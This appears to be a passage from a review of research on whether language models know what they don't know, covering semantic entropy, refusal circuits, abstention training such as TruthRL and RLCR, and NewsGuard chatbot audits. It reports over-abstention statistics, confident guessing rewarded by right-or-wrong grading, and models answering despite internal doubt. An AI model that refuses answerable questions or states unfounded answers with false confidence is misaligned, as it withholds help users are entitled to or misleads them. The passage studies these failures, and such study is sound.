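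The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, which is useful to developers. Some later training methods use a model's internal beliefs as labels for when to decline. But the experiment's training also changed the whole model, so the result is weaker evidence that an ordinary chatbot already makes such predictions.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy requires no such training. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and use a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is 0 when all the answers agree and increases as they scatter. (This is the simple version. The full one also uses the probabilities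 that the model assigns to its answers.)

The table applies the formula to examples that Farquhar and colleagues give from Llama 2 Chat 70B, with three sampled answers for each question.

| Question | Answers grouped by meaning | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which European country has fado as its national music? | Portugal (3) | 0 |
| What does the STARD10 protein do? | Regulates the cell's skeleton (1), inhibits an enzyme in meiosis (1), regulates fat metabolism in the liver (1) | 1.58 |
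| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | 1 October 1998 (2), 1998 (1) | 0.92 |

The model gives a new function for STARD10 each time, which is good evidence that it is guessing. The BSkyB answers are all correct, and their entropy is above zero only because the grouping treats a full date and a year as different answers.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which is also high when a model merely varies its wording, scored 0.691, and a classifier that read the model's final internal state scored 0.687. Most studies that look inside models use unanswerable questions or invented names, but this comparison used ordinary questions with known answers. On these questions, the internal state predicted errors to some extent, but not very reliably.

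The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA also detects uncertainty from variation among the model's possible answers, but it compares only two. In cases like STARD10, the model does carry a sign of its uncertainty, but it doesn't show in any single reply. A user who receives only one of the three descriptions cannot see that the model would have written something else on another attempt.

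### The pathway that declines by default

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognizable, such as a familiar name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how such features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

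Researchers found a pathway that makes the model decline to answer by default. When a question contains a familiar name, features for known entities suppress this pathway and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, the pathway stays active and the model declines.

This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. A user might ask for the birthday of a minor novelist whose name appears in thousands of documents but whose birthday appears in only one. The familiar name switches off the default refusal, but the model has no date to recall, so it writes a plausible one. Lindsey and colleagues could produce both refusals and hallucinations by intervening on the pathway, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between the features and the replies.

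Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. This produced directions, patterns that researchers can add to the activations or subtract from them. Some of these directions indicate whether the model recognizes, for example, an athlete or a movie. The conference version reports that changing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent attributes for ones it didn't.

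The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant, but the directions still affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the model learns to recognize names during pretraining and that later training connects this ability to declining. The directions also disrupted the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

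These two studies suggest that models register unfamiliar names and often act on that signal. But recognizing a name is a poor guide to whether the model has a particular fact about the person or thing named. The singleton rate of Kalai and colleagues is the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data, and a model that recognizes the name may not register that it lacks one of them.

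### What changing a signal can show

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. If a probe can separate answerable from unanswerable questions, the activations contain information about the difference, but the model may not use that information.

In steering, researchers add a pattern to a model's activations as it runs, or subtract it, to test whether the pattern can affect the reply. Ablation removes a component to test whether the model's behavior depends on it. Both need a comparison with random changes of similar size, because a large enough disturbance will alter almost any reply. Even a successful test doesn't establish what the pattern represents. A pattern that makes a model say "I don't know" might represent missing knowledge or just a cautious way of speaking.

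In November 2026, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used steering to compare the three reasons for abstaining in the survey by Wen and colleagues: ambiguous queries, missing knowledge and human values. They built pairs of questions that differ as little as possible:

- For ambiguity, they removed the year from a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out.
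- For missing knowledge, they replaced *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*, in a question about who wrote it.
- For human values, they replaced picking a front-door lock with drafting a meal plan in a request for a tutorial.

For each reason to abstain, they averaged the model's activations over 64 questions that call for abstention and subtracted the average over the answerable questions paired with them. The difference, scaled to a standard length, is the abstention direction. They then tested it on 128 new pairs.

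In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, subtracting any of the three directions (for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmful requests) in the middle layers made the model abstain less. Adding the ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions made it abstain more often when it should. For example, when a user asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model confidently answered 1940, but with the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. Refusals of harmful requests could not increase because the model already refused all of them. Random directions had no clear effect. Adding any of the three directions also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered, so steering can reduce hallucination but increase over-abstention.

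The three directions overlap slightly. Itai and colleagues measure the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layers where steering worked best, the similarity was 0.190 between missing knowledge and human values, 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and human values. Random directions usually come within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real, but even at 0.190 only about 4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

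Even this small overlap can affect replies. When the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, the model at first wrote that it could not recall the character. After they subtracted the direction for *human values*, it answered that Emily Lacey played her. A developer who weakened this direction to reduce excessive safety refusals could also cause more hallucinations. It is unclear how much safety refusals and knowledge refusals share in other models. Itai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Son and colleagues that compared the two in three models and found that a common component dominated both.

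The direction for missing knowledge comes entirely from invented entities, and the test questions follow the same templates. The direction may therefore represent unfamiliar names, much like the one Ferrando and colleagues found. The experiment does not test whether the direction also responds when the model knows the name of a real novel but not who wrote it.

### How a decision to answer builds up

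*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examines why a model would answer despite an internal sign that it shouldn't. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible first word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 words that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". If this margin is positive, the model leans toward answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

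They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Each set included questions that were unanswerable for a different reason: no one knows the answer, the passage does not contain it, or a necessary document is missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models leaned toward answering more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

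To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the most promising attention heads and MLP sublayers (which process each position in the text separately). They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open or close every gate. Components whose gates resist this pressure matter to the decision. The resulting circuit contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

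In these models, support for answering builds up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ends up abstaining. Late layers reverse this when the model correctly abstains, but their correction is too weak when it answers a question it should have declined. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the error as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

They tested this account by strengthening each group of components up to threefold:

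| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen abstention components | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Strengthen answering components | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the abstention components prevented about 10 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions and caused about 10 needless refusals per 100 answerable ones. The models declined more often but did not get better at choosing when to decline.

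The ablation results fit this account less well. Removing the "answering" components made the models answer more often, changing 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 3.4% the other way. It also made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question, lowering AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 after random removals. These components evidently help the model tell the questions apart as well as making it more likely to answer, so the names of the two groups are too simple.

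The best evidence for an unused signal comes from a small classifier that received each circuit component's contribution as a separate input. It decided correctly whether to answer 81.4% of the time, against 69.2% for the models' own margins, and cut needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier given random components did no better than the margins. The circuit therefore seems to contain information that the models lose when they combine the contributions into one decision. Some of the advantage may come from training the classifier on the same question sets used to test it, since its average gain fell to 6.9 points on two sets it had not seen.

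Semantic entropy scored close to chance in this comparison, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. One likely reason is that a model may give consistent replies to an unanswerable question, either declining every time or making the same unwarranted assumption every time. A method that detects guesses about obscure proteins can therefore fail on questions with no answer. The commit-abstain circuit may in turn fail to detect wrong answers to answerable questions, since Nguyen and colleagues did not study them.

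### Reasoning models that notice a flaw and carry on

Researchers can also look for signs of doubt in the intermediate steps of reasoning models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open models unsolvable math problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems, but they did so for only 16.9% to 54.2% of them, in line with AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning models often overlook missing details.

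DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the five, invented an answer to 27.8% of the problems and failed to reach a conclusion on another 55.3%, often returning to the same difficulty until it reached its length limit.

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the models' reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models recognize the flaw in an unsolvable problem and answer anyway, but this evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Once a model has written that a number is missing, a probe may only be detecting that sentence. The researchers also interrupted the models and asked them to explain why the problem was unanswerable, but this revealed that it was.

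Their intervention provides better evidence. When the probe indicated an unsolvable problem, the system warned the model that information might be missing and instructed it not to guess. Abstention rose to between 60.9% and 78.2%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. The warning surely accounts for part of the gain, but its timing mattered too. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, abstention reached 73.9% when the probe triggered the warning, compared with 41.6% when an intermediate "I don't know" from the model triggered it. The probe therefore detected useful information that was often absent from the model's intermediate answers.

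### Familiar names and firmly held errors

The evidence for an unused signal is strongest for questions with a missing premise or an invented name. It is much weaker for questions about real but obscure facts, which make up most of SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. The results on ordinary factual questions come from Kadavath and colleagues and from Farquhar and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 or earlier.

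Most of the models are also small. Itai and colleagues used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the largest model Nguyen and colleagues used had 35 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial chatbot whose internal pathway these studies trace. Steering and ablation require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on closed models such as Claude Fable 5.1. Larger models may well have better signals. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the larger model in each family was generally better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, but that doesn't show how a model many times larger would behave.

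Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy cannot detect errors that come from learning something false, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample.

A model can also answer wrongly about a subject it recognizes. The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently responded with Dubai to an Arabic prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Because the tower is so well known, a safeguard that looks for unfamiliar names would let the answer through.

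## Training experiments that teach models to say they do not know

If a model has some internal sign of what it doesn't know, developers can try to train it to act on that sign. The usual method, called abstention fine-tuning, doesn't require looking inside the model. Researchers ask the model many questions with known answers and mark the ones it gets wrong as unknown. They then replace the correct answers to those questions with "I don't know" and train the model on the edited set.

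Suppose a model correctly names the capital of Peru but gives the wrong birthday for a minor novelist. The training data would contain "Lima" for the first question and "I don't know" for the second, even though the researchers know the right birthday. They hope the model will learn to decline other questions it can't answer. Because the labels depend on what a particular model can answer, researchers have to repeat the procedure for every new model.

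### The first methods and what they cost

R-Tuning, by Zhang and colleagues (2023), is the early method that later researchers most often compare against. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng and colleagues built an "I don't know" dataset on the same principle. They also trained models on pairs of replies to prefer admitting ignorance to giving a wrong answer. Both methods can make a model decline questions it used to answer correctly.

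In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this loss when they re-ran R-Tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown only if all 256 were wrong. They then tested the model on four sets of factual questions without giving it any documents. On average, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers from 53 to 34 per 100 questions, but also reduced correct ones from 32 to 20. This trade is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one.

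The strict rule for marking questions as unknown may explain why so many wrong answers remained. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly has about a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. The question then counts as known, and the training data contain a definite answer that the model would almost never give on its own.

The R-Tuned model also did badly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It declined 91% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. Excessive caution was probably only part of the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, with no refusals in the data, lowered accuracy to 16%. The model may therefore have been right to decline many of the problems, but only because the training had damaged its ability to do math.

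### Questions near the boundary

Marking questions as known or unknown is hard because a model's answers vary. If a model gets each of two questions right half the time and researchers sample one answer to each, they may well mark one question as known and the other as unknown, although the model knows both equally well. Training on these labels would teach it to answer one and decline the other without teaching it a distinction it could apply to new questions. Lucky guesses and correct answers in an unexpected format also lead to wrong labels.

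An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove such cases before training. They first test a model on 10,000 trivia questions and train a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether it will answer correctly. The probe uses a flat surface to separate questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Many questions of both kinds lie close to this surface, in what the researchers call the gray zone. For the tenth of questions nearest the surface, the probe does little better than chance (AUROC below 0.6).

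The method, called GeoDe (short for geometric denoising), then applies the probe to new questions and keeps only the quarter that lie farthest from the surface. For each of these questions, the training data contain the correct answer if the probe predicts that the model knows it, and "I don't know" otherwise.

An and colleagues use a score that combines how well the trained model keeps the correct answers it gave before with how well it declines the questions it used to get wrong. For Llama 3 8B, the combined score on trivia was 77.1 with GeoDe and 74.4 with R-Tuning. On SimpleQA, which was not part of the training, the scores were 30.7 and 25.4. Qwen3-8B improved by a similar amount on trivia but by less than a point on SimpleQA.

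The choice of training questions mattered. Training Qwen3-8B on the quarter of questions nearest to the surface gave a trivia score of 73.2, compared with 77.6 for the farthest quarter. But a much simpler filter worked almost as well. Sampling ten answers to each question and keeping only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time gave a score of 76.2, between the scores of GeoDe's two versions. Clean labels are clearly useful, but the probe seems to add little beyond repeated sampling.

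An and colleagues also report results from a test in which the model receives documents that contain the answer. The table gives these results as counts per 100 questions. The "Probe labels only" method takes its labels from a probe but keeps the questions in the gray zone.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 71.2 | 28.8 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 | 11.8 | 27.2 |
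| Probe labels only (read before the answer) | 67.3 | 13.0 | 19.7 |
| GeoDe (read after the answer) | 55.8 | 9.2 | 35.0 |

GeoDe gave the fewest wrong answers and had the highest combined score, but it lost 15 correct answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones, while the method without a filter lost only 4 to avoid about 16. If each wrong answer cancels one correct answer, the unfiltered method is the best of the four and GeoDe is worse than R-Tuning. The ranking of these methods therefore depends heavily on the penalty for errors, as does the ranking of the commercial models on AA-Omniscience.

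The mix of training examples also affects how cautious the model becomes. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share marked as known. As this share rose, the models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The researchers conclude that abstention fine-tuning can't eliminate hallucination and over-abstention at the same time.

### How other training makes models less willing to decline

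Some fine-tuning done for purposes other than honesty makes models less likely to say they do not know. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can encourage hallucination. One plausible explanation is that, along with the facts, the model learns a habit of stating things that its earlier training gave it no basis for.

The experiments by Wei and colleagues are consistent with this. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the correct answers to all the training questions, whether or not the model knew them, it stopped declining questions altogether. Without documents, its wrong answers rose from 53 to 75 per 100 questions, and its correct answers fell from 32 to 25. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new facts, though. The fall in math accuracy suggests that the training may also have disrupted the model's step-by-step reasoning,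 which could have caused some of the factual errors.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because many developers of reasoning models reward only correct final answers. In *The hallucination tax of reinforcement finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao argue that such a reward, like right-or-wrong grading, discourages models from admitting ignorance. They call the loss of honesty that comes with greater accuracy a "hallucination tax".

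Estimates of how much reinforcement learning reduces abstention vary widely. With a right-or-wrong reward on factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from declining about 15% of questions to declining none. Training on math problems seems to reduce abstention less. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tested models on AbstentionBench before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on math. The share of unanswerable questions the models declined fell by 2.0 percentage points at 14 billion parameters, 3.3 at 8 billion and 3.8 at 4 billion. But it fell by 17.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family.

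The smaller losses are consistent with the drop of one or two points that Kirichenko and colleagues found in the Tülu 3 models. The two kinds of training plausibly differ because a model training on factual questions it can't answer can often choose between declining and guessing, and the reward favors guessing. Math problems it can solve present this choice less often. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore eliminate abstention, but it doesn't have to, and the subject of the training questions probably matters a great deal.

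### Rewards that make declining worthwhile

TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, changes the reward so that declining is better than being wrong:

- correct answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −1

This is the threshold rule with L = 1, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The researchers compare this reward with a two-way version that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

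They use a common training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several replies to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average. It makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose the model writes two replies to a question, one wrong and the other "I don't know". Under the two-way reward, both get −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the three-way reward, the wrong answer gets −1 and the refusal gets 0. The refusal is half a point above the average of −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to decline this question.

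If the group instead contains two correct answers and one refusal, the average is about 0.67, so the refusal is below average and becomes less likely. In general, a refusal is above average when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group with at least one correct answer discourages refusals, but by their formula this holds only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The training can therefore make the model refuse more often on some questions and less often on others, without anyone marking questions as known or unknown in advance.

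The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with reference web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B per 100 questions. The declined column is 100 minus the correct and wrong answers. The researchers call the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate.

| Training | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
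| None | No | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| R-Tuning | No | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Two-way reward | No | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| None | Yes | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| R-Tuning | Yes | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Two-way reward | Yes | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, TruthRL removed about 33 wrong answers and only one correct answer per 100 questions. R-Tuning declined nearly as many questions but left more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so it was much worse at choosing which to decline.

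However, comparing TruthRL with the untrained model understates how many correct answers it loses. The two-way reward shows how many questions the model can answer correctly when the same kind of training aims only at accuracy. Compared with that version, TruthRL gave about 6 fewer correct answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions without documents, and about 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones with documents. Most users would accept that exchange. The loss was larger for Qwen2.5-7B without documents. TruthRL lowered its correct answers from 22.7 to 18.6 per 100 questions, while the two-way reward raised them to 28.6.

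#### Changing the reward for declining

A developer can adjust how cautious the model becomes by changing the reward for refusing. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal some value *r* between them, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r* on CRAG with documents. The thresholds in the table are calculated from this formula.

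| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 reduced correct answers by about 1 and wrong answers by 7.5. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced correct answers by 6 and wrong answers by less than 4. The model would otherwise have correctly answered about 63% of the extra questions it declined in this last step. If it had followed the rule perfectly, its chance of success on these questions would have been between 50% and 75%, and 63% falls within that range. The figures come from separately trained models, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that training can move the threshold for answering roughly where a developer wants it.

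The reward is useful only if the grader judges answers accurately. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether answers were correct. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. Presumably the check rejected many correct answers because of their wording, and the model learned that answers were rarely rewarded.

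Fixed labels also seem less useful than comparisons made during training. When the researchers gave the model a bonus for declining questions it had failed in all 256 earlier attempts, its average score (correct minus wrong answers) fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest the labels had gone out of date, because training changes which questions the model can answer.

### Rewards for stating confidence accurately

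Another approach is to let the model answer every question but train it to state how likely the answer is to be right. Users or developers can then decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

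where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts and other predictions.

If the model says it is 90% confident, it scores 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If its real chance of being right is only 30%, claiming 90% confidence would score an average of 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27. Stating 30% would score an average of 0.09, the highest average possible for this answer.

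A model that honestly states its chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average. This increases with *p*, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be correct. Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic score can remove this incentive. An honest model with an even chance of being right would then earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 it would earn by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

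Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that come with several paragraphs of text. In two thirds of the examples, they had removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer the question. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error of 0.37 on the original questions means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

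| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR came within one percentage point of the accuracy of conventional training and almost eliminated calibration error on the task used for training. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

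The model always answers, so its error rate is 100% minus its accuracy, or about 38% on the original task. A developer could make it decline by withholding answers below a chosen confidence, but Damani and colleagues don't report how this would change the numbers of correct and wrong answers. The benefit would probably be only moderate. On the original task, a correct answer had a 69% chance of receiving a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% would be chance. The average probability that the conventionally trained model gave to the words of its answer did slightly better, at 72%, although it was badly calibrated. On the other six tests, RLCR did better (68% against 60%), but its stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. When the subject is new to the model, showing only answers with at least 75% confidence would therefore let through many more errors than the stated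 confidence implies.

### Training a model to compare reasoning

Cognitive pairwise training, by Li and colleagues, teaches a model to judge which of two solutions to a math problem has better reasoning. It comes before reinforcement learning and includes no reward for declining and no examples of refusals. The researchers hope that a model that can spot bad reasoning in someone else's solution will also notice it in its own and decline more often.

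The researchers collected solutions to 8,556 problems from models of three sizes and paired them to prevent easy shortcuts. Some pairs, for example, contain a correct solution from a small model and a wrong one from a larger model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, compared each pair eight times, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least five verdicts agreed. A final selection left about 70,000 training examples. The model being trained then went through ordinary training on math solutions and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

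The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter version. The last two columns come from AbstentionBench, using a prompt that doesn't mention abstention.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Math accuracy | Unanswerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions only | 67.2% | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| About eight times as many math solutions | 65.9% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
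| Comparisons, then math solutions | 69.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |

The comparisons improved both measures, but training on more math solutions instead, to match the amount of data, produced most of the gain in abstention (second row). At 4 billion parameters, this simpler method did better than the comparisons, declining 53.6% of unanswerable questions against 49.9%. The comparisons therefore seem to help at 14 billion parameters, but not reliably at every size. Even the best of these models answered nearly half the questions it should have declined.

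Li and colleagues also trained a model directly on refusals of unanswerable math problems, which makes it possible to measure over-abstention. This model had a better overall abstention score than the one trained on comparisons. But with 14 billion parameters and the ordinary prompt, it answered 76.7% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 85.2% for the other model. When the prompt explicitly encouraged abstention, the figures were 68.1% and 84.0%.

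### Does the model learn its own limits?

A model could learn to decline questions for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. It might avoid certain subjects, such as birthdays or minor novelists, or decline questions that most models would find hard. Testing it on new subjects can rule out some of these shortcuts.

TruthRL transfers fairly well to other datasets. After training on the factual questions in CRAG, the model declined only 2.7% of the math problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. It also gave fewer wrong answers on all three factual question sets it hadn't trained on. R-Tuning, by contrast, transferred poorly to GSM8K.

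An and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to abstain on trivia questions also made them abstain more often on unanswerable questions. When simply instructed to decline if unsure, Llama 3 8B abstained on 78% of questions about invented entities and 50% of questions with false premises. With R-Tuning, those rates rose to 98% and 92%. However, invented names are easy to recognize as unfamiliar, and the tests contain no similar answerable questions that would show whether the model also declines questions it could answer.

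Wei and colleagues also tested TruthRL on CRAG questions that almost none of their trained models could answer. It declined 84.5% of these, compared with 24% of the whole set, so it was clearly selective. But these questions were hard for every version of the model, so TruthRL may have learned to recognize hard questions in general. A stronger test would use questions that one model knows and another doesn't, as Kadavath and colleagues did. None of these newer studies reports such a test for refusals.

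The prompt also affects the results. Wei and colleagues instructed every model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Li and colleagues tested with and without such an instruction. One model with 4 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to abstain, scored 74.9 with the instruction and 62.3 without it. An ability to abstain that depends on such an instruction may be of little use in ordinary conversations.

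### What small open models can tell us about commercial ones

Nearly all of these experiments use models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest, a TruthRL run, uses Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The table gives averages per 100 questions over the same four question sets. It includes two commercial models that Wei and colleagues tested without further training.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
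|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7 | 28.6 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with TruthRL | 50.9 | 21.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 28.3 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 66.7 | 32.7 | 0.6 |

TruthRL reduced the larger model's wrong answers by about 8 per 100 questions without reducing its correct answers overall, compared with a reduction of over 30 in the model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models start with fewer errors and decline more often, so there is less for this training to improve. The trained Llama model made fewer errors than GPT-5 but gave 14 fewer correct answers. It would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did about twice as much harm as a correct one did good. It also had the advantage of training on one of the four question sets.

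Rewards should affect behavior in the same way in models of any size, but the exact gains are much less likely to carry over. Commercial models have already had extensive training that companies mostly don't disclose, and which may include similar rewards. Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, gives very few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, so Google evidently has some way to make a large model decline.

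Commercial chatbots also have to handle much more than short factual questions. In these experiments, a grader can compare each reply with a reference answer and assign a reward within seconds. A long medical explanation or a summary of a legal dispute has no such reference answer, so developers would need a grader that can judge which claims are true and which omissions matter. The failure of the rule-based check in TruthRL shows how badly training can go when the grader is wrong.

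## Audits of public chatbots, their refusals and their false claims

Outsiders can audit a commercial chatbot by asking it questions and checking the replies, though they can't retrain it or examine its weights. Such an audit tests the whole product, including its search engine, hidden instructions and filters. The results are closer to what people see than those from testing the bare model, but the auditor sees only the finished reply and so learns less about what caused it.

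NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and keeps a catalog of false claims, has run a long series of chatbot audits. They test whether chatbots repeat false claims already in circulation, whereas SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test for falsehoods that start with the model, as when a chatbot invents a meaning for PGGB.

### How NewsGuard sorts the replies

For each round, NewsGuard picks ten claims from its catalog, on politics, health, international affairs and companies. According to the *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts put each claim to every chatbot in three ways. As an "innocent user", they ask about the claim neutrally. In a leading prompt, they ask for more details as if the claim were true. As a "malign actor", they try to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. That makes 30 prompts per chatbot, or 300 replies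 from ten chatbots.

The analysts then sort the replies into three categories. A debunk refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation. A non-response neither repeats nor refutes it, as in "I do not have enough context to make a judgment". A reply that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even if the chatbot also urges caution.

Non-responses include more than admissions of ignorance. If a chatbot refuses on grounds of harm to write propaganda for the malign actor, but doesn't explain that the claim is false, its reply counts as a non-response. Other non-responses may follow a company's rules about sensitive topics. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports tests of three chatbots before the British general election of July 2024. Google's Gemini often declined questions about the election, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered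 them. This difference probably reflects company policy more than what each chatbot knew.

NewsGuard also publishes a broader "fail rate", which adds non-responses to false claims. Counting a non-response as a failure makes sense for an old hoax that dozens of fact-checkers have refuted. But if a claim is a day old and nobody has checked it, "I can't confirm this" may be the best available reply, and the fail rate counts it the same as repeating a false claim.

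### What changed when chatbots stopped declining

In NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their replies, gave non-responses in 31% and debunked the claim in 51%. A year later, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that they repeated false claims in 35% of replies and gave no non-responses. The company calls this a "structural tradeoff". As chatbots gained live web search, they stopped citing outdated training data as a reason to decline and started repeating what they found on unreliable pages.

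The loss of non-responses probably explains only part of the rise in false claims. In August 2024 the chatbots gave a substantive reply to 69% of prompts, and 26% of those replies (18 out of 69) were false. If they had also answered the other 31% of prompts and been wrong equally often, 26% of all replies would have been false, rather than 18%. This accounts for 8 of the 17 points by which false claims rose. The other 9 points must come from worse answers, harder claims or chance.

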